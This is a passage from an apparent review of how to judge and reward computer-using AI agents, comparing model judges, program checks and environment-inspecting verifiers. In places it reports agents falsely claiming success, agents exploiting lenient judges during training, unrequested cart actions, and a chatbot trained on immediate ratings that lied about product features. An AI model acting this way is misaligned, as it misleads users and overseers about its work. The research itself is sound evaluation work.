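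Removing the text harmed the judge's verdicts several times more on web tasks than on average, since the words an agent typed into a search box may not appear on the last few pages. Changing the screenshots altered no more verdicts than asking the same judge again did.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative more than on the screen, and that this is why a confident closing claim fools them. Their results only partly support the first conclusion. They compared removing all the text with changing which screenshots the judge saw, but the judge always had at least one screenshot. Most of the loss from removing the text also seems to come from removing the actions, since removing the reasoning alone caused a loss of only 1.8 points. None of these tests removed just the closing claim, so they don't show how many of the errors it caused.

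A smaller experiment in AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of 1,302 web runs with expert labels, removed the screen entirely. Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and varied how it saw the final page, but gave it the agent's history in every condition. None of the 12 judges they tested on the benchmark reached a precision of 70%.

| Record of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
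| None | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The judge achieved most of its performance without seeing the page. Adding a screenshot or a tree helped, but adding both was no better overall than adding one. Adding a screenshot also cut the judge's recall in detecting that an agent had been repeating itself from 59% to 19%, perhaps because a small model makes less use of the history when it also has an image. Precision was slightly higher with the tree for GPT-4o and with the screenshot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so neither was consistently better across models.

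*RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behaviour by computer-using agents, similarly reports that adding screenshots generally made little difference to the judge's verdicts, except in tasks involving office software or user accounts. But that judge had to decide whether the agent intended to do something risky, and an agent's text is better evidence of its intentions than of its results.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues recommend giving judges the full text. That is reasonable for sorting existing runs, where even a 1.8-point gain in accuracy is worth having. A developer who uses the verdicts as rewards might prefer to leave out the agent's reasoning, because training can change what the agent writes.

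### Choosing screenshots for each requirement

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, take a different approach in what they call the Universal Verifier. It works in several steps.

1. A model turns the task into a list of separate requirements before it sees the run, so that it can't adapt the list to what the agent did.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each requirement.
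3. The verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each requirement, and prefers later ones when there is a tie.
4. It scores the requirements once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim, and if a screenshot contradicts the agent, the verifier believes the screenshot.
5. It looks for harmful actions that nobody requested, then decides whether the user's goal was met.

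Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier judges on the sets of 140 and 106 web runs from the previous section. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the 140-run set.

| Judge and language model | Records | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | Up to 30 screenshots, closing message | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 0.31, 0.28 |
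| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | Same | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% | 0.46, 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | Screenshots relevant to the task, action log | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 0.45, 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | Same | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% | 0.36, 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | Screenshots relevant to each requirement, action log, closing message | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 0.67, 0.61 |

The Universal Verifier accepted very few failures but rejected nearly a third of the successes. Its kappa with human verdicts was 0.64 on the first set. It reached about 0.7 during development, but repeated runs with identical prompts ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

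The second set is the fairer test because the lead author spent three weeks refining the verifier through 32 experiments on the first set, and the team's own annotators labelled those runs using the principles behind the verifier's design. On the second set, which outside annotators labelled, the verifier had a reward gap of 0.61 and WebVoyager's judge had 0.54 when both used GPT-5.2, a much smaller advantage than on the first set.

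Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the verifier handles screenshots, but their comparison changes too many things at once to show this. They report that better lists of requirements accounted for roughly half the improvement in kappa during development. WebJudge also chooses relevant screenshots from the whole run, yet with the same language model it had the lowest reward gap on both sets. Selecting screenshots may still be important, but probably only when the judge knows which requirement each one should confirm.

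The method is also expensive. Judging one typical run with 47 screenshots and three requirements took 65 model calls. Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate that even a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 making one call per verdict. At 65 calls per verdict, that training run would need more than 3 million calls, although some could go to cheaper models.

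### Do more screenshots help?

The OSReward team also varied the number of final screenshots from 1 to 16, and accuracy rose and fell by two or three points with no trend. Rosset and colleagues argue that a judge needs evidence from the whole run. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results when a judge examines every step.

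These findings can be reconciled because the tests varied different things. If a run has 100 steps and the page that contradicts the agent's answer appears at step 20, neither the last 5 nor the last 16 screenshots would include it, but a method that searches the whole run could find it.

That can't be the full explanation, since many phone tasks take only about a dozen steps, and 16 screenshots cover every step. The text log of the agent's actions probably accounts for much of the rest. Every judge in the OSReward test received this log for all earlier steps, so an extra screenshot often repeated information the judge already had. WebVoyager's judge receives no action log and has to rely on screenshots for the earlier steps.

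How the judge reads the screenshots also matters. Yang and colleagues' CRATE goes through the run one step at a time. For each step, a model looks at the screen before the action and notes the relevant details and the action's likely effect. In a separate call, a model reads these notes with the final screenshot and gives a verdict. The researchers compared CRATE with a judge that sees only the final state and with SPA-Bench's method, which shows a judge the whole run at once.

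| Method | AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld, GPT-4o | Physical phone, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Physical phone, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 74.6% | 87.7% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| Final state only | 91.2% | 87.7% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Notes on each step | 93.0% | 90.4% | 83.9% | 80.6% |

Showing the whole run at once lowered the scores of Qwen, the open model, much more than those of GPT-4o. On AndroidWorld, Qwen scored below the 77% it would have got by rejecting every run. The methods used different prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a weaker judge can lose more from a long input than it gains from the extra evidence.

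CRATE's lead over the final-state judge is small. Their accuracy differed by one to three runs on test sets of 116 and 62 runs. CRATE balanced precision and recall better because the final screen often lacked the evidence to confirm a success, and the final-state judge tended to reject such runs. But CRATE's notes can also be wrong, because the model infers an action's effect from the screen before the action. It may record that the agent saved a file when the save failed, and the error remains unless a later screen reveals it.

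Earlier screenshots should help most on long runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Sun, Cheng and colleagues compared eight judges with the benchmark's own checking programs. For runs longer than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%, and the judges' false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. The team thinks this happened because five final screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. This is plausible, but long tasks are also harder to judge for other reasons, and the reference verdicts came from programs instead of people. To test the explanation, researchers would need to vary which screenshots the judges see, keep the text, prompt and model the same, and report the results for long runs separately.

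### Reading the application's state

Screenshots can't show whether a task was done if the deciding fact never appeared on screen. OpenComputer, a collection of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, uses programs to read such facts directly. For each application, a coding agent wrote checks that use whichever source is most reliable, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. A task has about seven checks on average, and its reward is the share that pass.

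Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 completed runs and compared their verdicts with those of the program checks and a model judge. Using the same checklist, the program checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs and the model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual items, where the program checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

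The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence for each item, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could also ask for more, so it wasn't limited to the last few screenshots. It still had trouble with small details in crowded windows. In one example, the agent was asked to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The result looked nearly right in the screenshot, but a program that read the workbook could retrieve the exact contents of each cell.

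The study favours the program checks in two ways. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because code couldn't fully verify them. In a diagram editor, for instance, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. The checks had also gone through a round of repairs. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people on 85.2% of the same tasks, or about 102, only seven more than the judge did.

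Program checks can themselves be wrong. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the program checks with a model's verdict. They found at least one disagreement in 159 runs, and traced 76 of these to errors in the checks. In one, the agent had correctly tagged three photographs, but the program wrongly failed four of the ten items because it looked for the tags in a database file where the photo editor no longer kept them. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 cases.

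### What program checks miss

Whoever writes a program check also has to decide in advance what counts as success. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a listing for a particular phone and make an offer. If the check accepts only one listing, an agent that makes an offer on another equally suitable one will fail. Such wrong rejections seem to be common. In AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own rule-based checks had an overall precision of 83.8%, higher than any model judge, but they accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful.

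When used for training, model judges tend to reward unfinished work, while program checks tend to withhold reward from good but unexpected solutions. This may teach the agent to follow the route the check's author had in mind, and a check that rejects nearly half of all successes wastes much of the agent's experience.

Program checks can also overlook damage. If the check for the edited file looks only for "Thursday", it will pass an agent that deleted the rest of the document. The people who write the checks can anticipate some of these problems. One OpenComputer task asks the agent to build a collection of recipe notes, and its checks require exactly five notes, so an agent that creates extra ones fails. But nobody can list every possible side effect. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to compare delivery options for a car part and added the part to the shopping cart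 instead. After scoring the requirements, their verifier searches the run for such actions, which a check of the expected final state would not do.

The checking procedure may alter the state it is supposed to measure. When an agent stops, OpenComputer's software tries to save the open document, in applications where saving matters, before running the checks. This prevents a forgotten save from hiding otherwise good work. But saving was part of the task in the file-editing example, so an agent that typed "Thursday" and stopped without saving could receive full reward. A developer who wants the agent to learn to save its work would have to read the disk before this automatic save.

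These weaknesses complicate comparisons between judges and existing benchmarks. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with the benchmarks' programs on about a quarter of desktop verdicts. In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, the judge accepted a run that the program rejected. The team reads this as more evidence that judges are lenient, which fits their results with human labels. But the same pattern would appear if the programs were rejecting valid solutions, as they often did in AgentRewardBench. Without human verdicts on the disputed runs, the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

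Disagreements between a judge and a program check help people choose which runs to inspect, as the 76 faulty checks in OpenComputer show, but they can't reveal errors that both evaluators make. If both accept a document because it contains "Thursday", and neither looks at the paragraphs the agent deleted, no disagreement will mark the run for inspection.

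## Does it help if the evaluator inspects the environment itself?

A program check covers only the parts of the environment its author specified, and a model judge can use only what the recording contains. Several teams have instead let a model examine the machine after the agent stops, by opening menus, reading files and querying databases until it has enough evidence for a verdict. Evaluators of this kind accept fewer failed attempts, but there is much less evidence that using them in training produces better agents.

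### A setting that no screenshot showed

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" mode on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel and found the switch, which was off. When it clicked, the panel closed, perhaps because it had timed out or the click had missed. The agent then reported that the mode was on. No screenshot showed the switch after the click, so even an evaluator with the complete recording would have had to guess whether the mode was on.

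The team's verifier starts with the evidence that is easiest to get, which is the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If those aren't enough, it opens earlier screenshots, and only then does it interact with the environment, using shell commands, Python code, or the mouse and keyboard. In this case the screenshots were inconclusive, so it looked at the live desktop and found a software-update notification, which cast doubt on the agent's claim. It opened the wrong menu, closed it, found the notification panel and saw that the switch was still off. It ran several shell commands as a further check, then judged with high confidence that the agent had failed.

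The notification was weak evidence, since it could have appeared before the agent clicked. The switch was decisive evidence and only a few clicks away. Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task is often easier than doing it, and report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of desktop tasks as the agent but correctly judged 83.1% of the runs as the verifier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a verifier that accepted every run would have been right 55.9% of the time.

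### Evidence gathering, step by step

Sun and colleagues turn this kind of inspection into a fixed procedure, which starts when the attempt ends.

1. The verifier inspects the context. It finds out which applications are present, where they keep their files and how their databases are organised.
2. It writes a list of requirements. Only the user's instruction can justify a mandatory one. If the verifier discovers that an application keeps notes in a certain directory, that tells it where to look, but storing the note there does not become a condition of success.
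3. It chooses checks of the interface or of stored data. Where possible, it tests each mandatory requirement in two different places, and the results decide what it examines next.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings. One confirmation from stored data marks a requirement as met, while marking it as unmet takes two refutations from separate checks. Anything else stays unknown.
5. The verdict is success if every mandatory requirement is met and failure if any is unmet. Otherwise the verifier abstains.

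Rejection needs more evidence than acceptance because a verifier that finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place. The first three steps depend on a language model's judgement, but separate software runs the checks and keeps its own record of them. The software discards any finding that cites a check that never ran. This stops the verifier from inventing evidence, but it can still misread the results of real checks.

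The software also labels each piece of evidence as attested or asserted, following the earlier distinction between observations of the task's state and records of what the agent intended or claimed. A file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after the action is attested. The agent's closing message and any screenshot from before the action took effect are asserted. The evaluator can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not to mark a requirement as met. This helps with the problem of judges believing an agent's confident account.

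A second label separates persistent state, such as files, databases and stored settings, from volatile state, such as the current screen or the clipboard. Only persistent evidence can confirm a requirement, so in the file-editing example, the window showing "Thursday" is attested but not sufficient. This rule suits tasks whose results an application stores. It probably leaves more verdicts undecided when the result is temporary, as when a user asks the agent to leave a certain page open.

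### Fewer false positives, many abstentions

Sun and colleagues compared their verifier with a model judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and with scripts that a model wrote for each task and ran once. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The reference verdicts came from each benchmark's own checking programs, and abstentions counted as rejections. ScienceBoard is a set of tasks in scientific software.

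| Benchmark | Evaluator | False positive rate | Successes accepted | Reward gap | Runs given a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Model judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 0.54 | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 84.8% | 0.68 | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Inspecting verifier | 7.7% | 87.9% | 0.80 | 82% |
| OSWorld | Model judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 0.47 | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 78.1% | 0.52 | 100% |
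| OSWorld | Inspecting verifier | 13.9% | 71.3% | 0.57 | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Model judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 0.35 | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 72.5% | 0.51 | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Inspecting verifier | 5.4% | 60.0% | 0.55 | 70% |

The inspecting verifier's improvement over the judge is clearest on ScienceBoard. Both accepted the same share of successes, but the judge accepted about 32 of the 129 failures, while the verifier accepted 7. The numbers on AndroidWorld are small. The verifier made three false positives there, and the judge's published precision implies it made about six.

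The scripts had full access to the machine, yet they accepted nearly as many failures as the judge did on two benchmarks and slightly more on the third, so access to the state is not enough. The model that wrote the scripts had not seen the results of the context inspection, and the scripts had no copy of the earlier state to compare with and couldn't abstain. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

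Abstaining automatically lowers the false positive rate, since a verifier that gives no verdict can't accept a failure. The published rates for OSWorld imply that the verifier abstained on about 79 of 361 runs, roughly 37 of them failures and 42 successes. It accepted 28 of the 164 failures on which it gave a verdict, or 17%. That is still well below the judge's 27.9%, although the judge also had to decide the difficult runs.

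By the same calculation, treating every abstention as a failure withholds reward from about a quarter of all successful OSWorld runs, so the choice of reward after an abstention is important enough to discuss separately. When the verifier gave a verdict, it agreed with the reference on 95.1% of AndroidWorld runs, 88.7% of OSWorld runs and 91.6% of ScienceBoard runs.

Cui and colleagues compared their inspecting verifier with a stronger judge than one that sees a single screenshot. This judge read the full action history and the last 15 screenshots, and it ran on the same model as the verifier. They also had people correct the reference verdicts. The published precision and recall imply that the verifier still accepted about half as many failures as this well-informed judge (about 12% against 24%), while accepting more of the successes (95% against 90%).

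The benefit of active checking mostly disappears when there is no machine to inspect. Sun and colleagues also ran their procedure on the OSReward recordings, where it could only search the saved frames and logs. It was right on 87.2% of runs, compared with 87.0% for one call to the same language model with five screenshots and the agent's text. On the hard subset, the procedure's accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for the single call, but much of that lead came from rejecting more runs, since balanced accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 68.3%. Most of the benefit of active checking seems to come from evidence that the recording doesn't contain.

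### Code, clicks and page outlines

On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues removed the tools that read files and databases, leaving only screenshots and outlines of the interface. The verifier then gave a verdict on 45% of runs instead of 82%, and accepted 58% of successful runs instead of 88%. It made three false positives in both versions, so losing access to the stored data made it abstain more often but not accept more failed runs, which is what the evidence rules should achieve. A file or database read supported every additional correct verdict in the full version.

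Cui and colleagues found almost the reverse on OSWorld. Removing shell and Python access lowered their verifier's accuracy only from 83.1% to 82.0%, while removing the mouse and keyboard lowered it to 79.4%. With no access to the environment, it reached 78.5%, about the same as the judge that read 15 screenshots. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues' verifier is allowed to look at the interface but not operate it, so it can check a closed panel only through code. A verifier that can click can open the panel. Code is faster and more exact where the developer controls the machine, but clicking also works in applications whose stored data the verifier can't access.

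For recorded web tasks, Sun and colleagues varied whether the verifier received screenshots, accessibility trees or both.

| Records | Accuracy | Settled by the evidence | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
| Trees | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

When the verifier couldn't decide a recorded run from the evidence, it fell back on a quick first judgement. Adding trees let it decide more than twice as many runs from the evidence, but accuracy stayed the same, so the new verdicts were no better on balance than the quick judgements they replaced. With trees alone, it decided even more runs and made more mistakes. How often a verifier can decide from its evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether that evidence is good enough.

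### What inspection costs and disturbs

One online verification took Sun and colleagues about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens, compared with 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens for a generated script. Searching an OSReward recording took about 350,000 tokens, roughly nine times as many as a live inspection, so reading the right file can use fewer tokens and be more reliable than looking through old frames. At 97 seconds per verdict, a modest training run with 51,200 verdicts would need about 1,400 hours of verifier time. Developers can run many verifications at once, but each one occupies a copy of the environment.

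An inspection can alter the state being judged, as OpenComputer's automatic save can. A verifier that clicks around looking for the "Do Not Disturb" switch might turn it on by accident. Sun and colleagues allow only read commands from a set list and compare the stored data before and after the inspection. They also save a snapshot of the machine's final state so that several verifications can start from the same point. Restoring it takes about fifteen seconds. Where no snapshot is available, the verifier gets one attempt, because replaying the agent's actions may not reproduce the state the agent left.

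### The checkers are also wrong

Most of these figures measure agreement with checking programs, which reject some successful runs. Two teams have also collected human verdicts. Cui and colleagues had people review all 361 OSWorld runs of one agent. They found no false positives among the runs the programs had passed, but two annotators agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 rejected runs were successes. In one, the user wanted a photograph named after the mountain in it, and the program didn't accept "Mount Huashan" as a name for Mount Hua. Correcting these labels raised the verifier's measured accuracy from 83.1% to 92.9%.

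In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a strong model judge over about 1,000 recorded runs and found 71 on which it disagreed with the rule-based verdict. A person who did not know which verdict was which sided with the judge on 48 of them. Much of the apparent leniency of model judges therefore comes from rule-based programs being too strict. Sun and colleagues likewise estimate that the official program was at fault in about 18 of their verifier's 28 false positives on OSWorld. The same errors must also inflate the false positive rates of the evaluators they compared it with, so correcting for them improves the verifier's absolute figures but may not widen its lead.

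### Do better verdicts train better agents?

Sun and colleagues report no training run, so their results can't show whether inspection helps training. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built to operate computers, with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts per task. With rewards from their verifier, which probes the environment, its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%. It reached 30.5% with rewards from ProRe, an earlier verifier that also probes the environment, and did worse with judges that only read recordings. The difference between the two probing verifiers is about 14 tasks out of 361, which could easily change with another training run. The result is encouraging, but the evaluators differed in their prompts and procedures as well as in their access to the environment. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), which proposes conditions for success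 and then checks them in the live environment, reports a similar 34.0% for an agent trained on its reward, but that score doesn't show how much the inspection contributed.

A separate paper also called *VeriCUA*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), trains the verifier as well. A small model, the Judge, reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots and writes three to five checks. It then either gives a verdict or calls a second model, the Probe, to examine the live interface. The Judge learns from the following rewards.

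| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when probing is worthwhile. If the Judge would be right with probability c from the screenshots alone, its expected reward is 1.7c − 0.7. If it would be right with probability d after probing, its expected reward is d − 0.3. When probing would make it certain to be right (d = 1), it should probe whenever c is below about 0.82. It should never abstain, because even a guess that is certain to be wrong gets a higher reward than abstaining. Sun and colleagues' verifier, by contrast, must abstain whenever its rules leave a requirement unresolved.

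The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge agreed with the checking programs on 82.0% of OSWorld runs. Untrained Judges, ranging from the same small model to GPT-5.4, agreed on between 74% and 82%. Across desktop, phone and web tasks together, the trained Judge averaged 74.1% agreement and the untrained ones 68–70%. Without probing, the trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld fell to 74.1%, partly because an unresolved verdict counts as a disagreement.

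Wang and colleagues then used different evaluators to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involve one application, and held back 74 tasks that involve several. The score is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts.

| Source of reward | All 280 tasks | 74 held-back tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge that only reads screenshots | 45.4% | 20.3% |
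| Untrained Judge with Probe | 45.7% | 20.3% |
| Trained Judge with Probe | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The last row corresponds to 132 solved tasks, compared with 127 for the judge that only reads screenshots and 123 before training. On the held-back set, the counts are 17, 15 and 13. The order is as hoped, but differences this small could come from chance.

A more basic problem is that this experiment may have barely tested inspection. The training logs show that the trained Judge requested an inspection in only 4.3% of its decisions while the agent was learning, so nearly all of the rewards came from the record alone. The Judge agreed with the checking programs 81.4% of the time, and at most about a quarter of its errors were successes it wrongly rejected. Most of the rest were failures it accepted, which a verifier is unlikely to catch if it rarely inspects the environment. The higher reward for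 verdicts reached without inspection may have taught the Judge to inspect too rarely.

Wan and colleagues' evaluator never touches the live environment. It condenses the recording of a run into a text timeline, then queries one screenshot at a time until it can score the run. They trained agents from two base models in three OSWorld domains, with 12 to 24 training tasks and the same number of test tasks per domain. They compared the evaluator's reward with the reward from OSWorld's own programs, which read the application's state. On the test tasks, success as measured by those programs averaged 3.3 points higher with the evaluator's reward (standard error 1.15). On the training tasks, success was higher with the programs' reward.

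A reward based on recordings can thus train an agent as well as one based on stored state, at least on small sets of tasks. Access to stored state may still help. The judge gave graded scores while the programs gave only a pass or a fail, and Wan and colleagues had calibrated the judge's scores on about 1,000 runs labelled by the programs. In one domain, though, training with a pass/fail version of the judge still beat training with the programs by 5.5 points. With so few training tasks, an agent may learn what a particular program accepts but carry little of it over to new tasks.

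A judge's offline score can reveal little about how well it works as a training reward. On one collection of recordings, CUAJudge, a checklist judge, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83.8, close to SeekJudge's 85.1. But in their logs of training one of the base models with CUAJudge as the reward, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge and by only 5.1 according to the programs. With SeekJudge as the reward, the pass rate rose by 13.7 points according to SeekJudge and by 9.5 according to the programs. CUAJudge was stricter than the programs at the start of training and more lenient by 17.7 points at the end, because the agent had changed.

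None of these studies trained two agents with the same verifier, giving the verifier access to the environment for only one of them. Such a comparison would directly measure how inspection affects training. It would also need to record how often the verifier used its access.

### Events that leave no trace

An inspection that starts after the attempt can't recover everything that happened during it. If an agent copies its answers from a forbidden source, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, the final state may look the same as after honest work. An agent that opened a private document before editing the right file may leave no sign on the disk. In these cases, the action log or a mid-run screenshot is better evidence than anything the verifier can find on the machine afterwards.

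The same is true of some ordinary mistakes. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that had to choose a park and gave a plausible answer, although a map on the screen 18 steps before the end had shown a closer one. Two of three judges passed the run, and the verifier caught the error only because the recording had kept that frame. Their online verifier also needs a copy of the original stored data to detect changes, and the developer has to make that copy before the attempt, without knowing what the agent will alter.

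## Should reward depend on facts the agent could not have known?

The agent that chose the wrong park had seen the closer one on the map, so it seems fair to mark the agent down. But an evaluator that inspects the machine, holds an answer key or waits for the consequences may learn facts that the agent never had. If the evaluator uses those facts to set the reward, it will sometimes punish good decisions and reward bad ones. Without them, it has to judge how sensible the decisions were given what the agent knew, which is often harder than checking the result.

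### A sound decision with a bad result

Suppose an agent has to buy a spare part that the user needs by Friday. It can order from one of two online suppliers or buy a lower-quality part from a local shop. An online order arrives in time only if the supplier has the part in stock. The agent can't see the stock, but it knows how often each supplier has had such parts in the past.

| Choice | Chance of being in stock | Reward if in stock | Reward if not | Expected reward |
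|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-stocked supplier | 70% | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Poorly stocked supplier | 30% | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Local shop | Always | 0.2 | n/a | 0.2 |

Ordering from the well-stocked supplier is the best choice on the evidence, yet 30% of such orders earn −1. If a careful agent orders from that supplier and a careless agent orders from the poorly stocked one, the careless agent earns 1 and the careful agent earns −1 in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3, if the two stocks are independent).

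A process reward would give the careful agent 0.4 every time, whatever happened to the parcel. The agent could then learn from one attempt what it would need many attempts to learn from an outcome reward. But the evaluator has to know the 70% delivery rate. An evaluator who believes the rate is 55% values the order at 0.1, below the shop's 0.2, and will train the agent to use the shop however many attempts it scores. An outcome reward needs no such estimate, because deliveries occur at the true rate.

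Outcome reward is therefore noisy but right on average, while process reward is less noisy but includes the evaluator's mistakes about the world. More attempts reduce the noise but not the mistakes. This seems to me the main argument for outcome reward where it is easy to run many attempts, and it weakens quickly where it is not. In Zhang and Fang's contract results, paying for a midpoint helps when the midpoint reveals what the agent chose, but not when it reflects only luck.

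### When averaging removes the luck

The agent can act only on its history, meaning what it has observed and done so far. Training can't teach it to order exactly when the part is in stock, because nothing in the history distinguishes those cases. Over many attempts, the average reward for action a after history h approaches

R(h, a) = Σ b(s | h) × R(s, a)

where b is the correct belief about the state s and the sum runs over all states. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, call this the reward function of the decision process from the agent's perspective. It is also what a process evaluator with correct beliefs would award, so with enough attempts the two kinds of reward favour the same choice.

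After a single order, ordering has a 30% chance of looking worse than the shop. The chance that the average falls below 0.2 is about 15% after ten independent orders and about 1% after a hundred.

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but these attempts often aren't independent because they all start from the same saved state. If the part is out of stock in that state, every order in the group fails and the shop looks best. With plain rewards, this error averages out across tasks, because ordering scores 0.8 more than the shop in 70% of groups and 1.2 less in the other 30%, for an average advantage of 0.2. But the original algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes information about the size of the difference.

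This division can reverse the result when losses are rare and large. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 in 95% of tasks and loses 100 in the other 5%, while the careful route always earns 0. The shortcut loses about 4 on average. If all attempts in a group face the same hidden fact, then after the division a loss of 100 counts no more than a gain of 1. The shortcut does better in 19 groups for every one in which it does worse, so training strengthens it, and more attempts don't correct this. Omitting the division restores the correct average.

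Some losses are so rare that they may never appear in training. If one purchase in 10,000 leads to fraud, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 training attempts include no case of it. Events may also occur at different frequencies in training than in the real world. If real suppliers have the part only half the time, ordering is worth 0, and an agent trained on the 70% figure makes the wrong choice.

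An agent that repeats the same few tasks many times can memorise hidden facts, such as that a part is out of stock in task 12. Its score on those tasks will then rise even though it has learned nothing about when to order. Using new tasks is a better remedy than repeating the old ones.

### From labelled steps to final answers and back

Researchers have compared the two kinds of feedback directly in mathematical reasoning, where luck means reaching a right answer by faulty steps. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers to school word problems as feedback on each step, and needed less labelling, but left more errors in the reasoning behind those answers. A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported that, on harder competition problems, a reward model trained on labels for every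 step picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers.

Developers nevertheless moved back towards rewarding outcomes. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, mainly with rules that checked the final answer. It reported that steps were hard to define and that a model could exploit learned step-level rewards.

Early RLHF systems trained a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from each point in a response, so that different tokens could receive different credit. GRPO dropped the critic and gives every token in a response the same credit. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes this change and argues for bringing the critic back, with access to facts the agent lacks.

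A critic of this kind only estimates how each step changed the expected outcome, without deciding what counts as good work. A process reward, by contrast, can favour a careful method even when the method adds nothing to the result. Both are still used in 2026, and the Universal Verifier scores process and outcome separately.

### Feedback after the consequences

Some outcomes arrive only after the evaluator has given a rating. *RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, distinguishes foresight ratings, which people base on what they expect the advice to lead to, from hindsight ratings, which they give after seeing the result. Foresight ratings are vulnerable because the advice shapes what people expect. But waiting for real results is slow and may expose people to harm, so the team simulated the results.

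1. A user asks a shopping chatbot about three products whose features are hidden from the user. The chatbot can see the full table of features.
2. The user buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model supplies the consequence, for example that the television lacks the 8K resolution the user required.
4. The evaluator compares two such episodes, and training continues as in ordinary RLHF.

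During training, Llama-3.1-70B simulated both the user's feedback and the consequences. The team also measured true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it. With simulated hindsight, both ratings and true utility rose.

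The researchers then had 200 people use pre-generated replies from two trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
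| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, although the first chatbot's customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters in this kind of task. However, the evidence covers a narrow set of scenarios, and the requirement was simple enough that one sentence of hindsight could show whether it had been met.

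In most of these cases the chatbot could see the fact that the user was missing, so it is fair to hold the chatbot responsible. The cases are harder when the table lists a feature as "not specified". An honest chatbot can then only say that it doesn't know, and a user who buys anyway may be disappointed and give a low rating. As with the spare part, this bad luck averages out if the simulated results occur at realistic rates.

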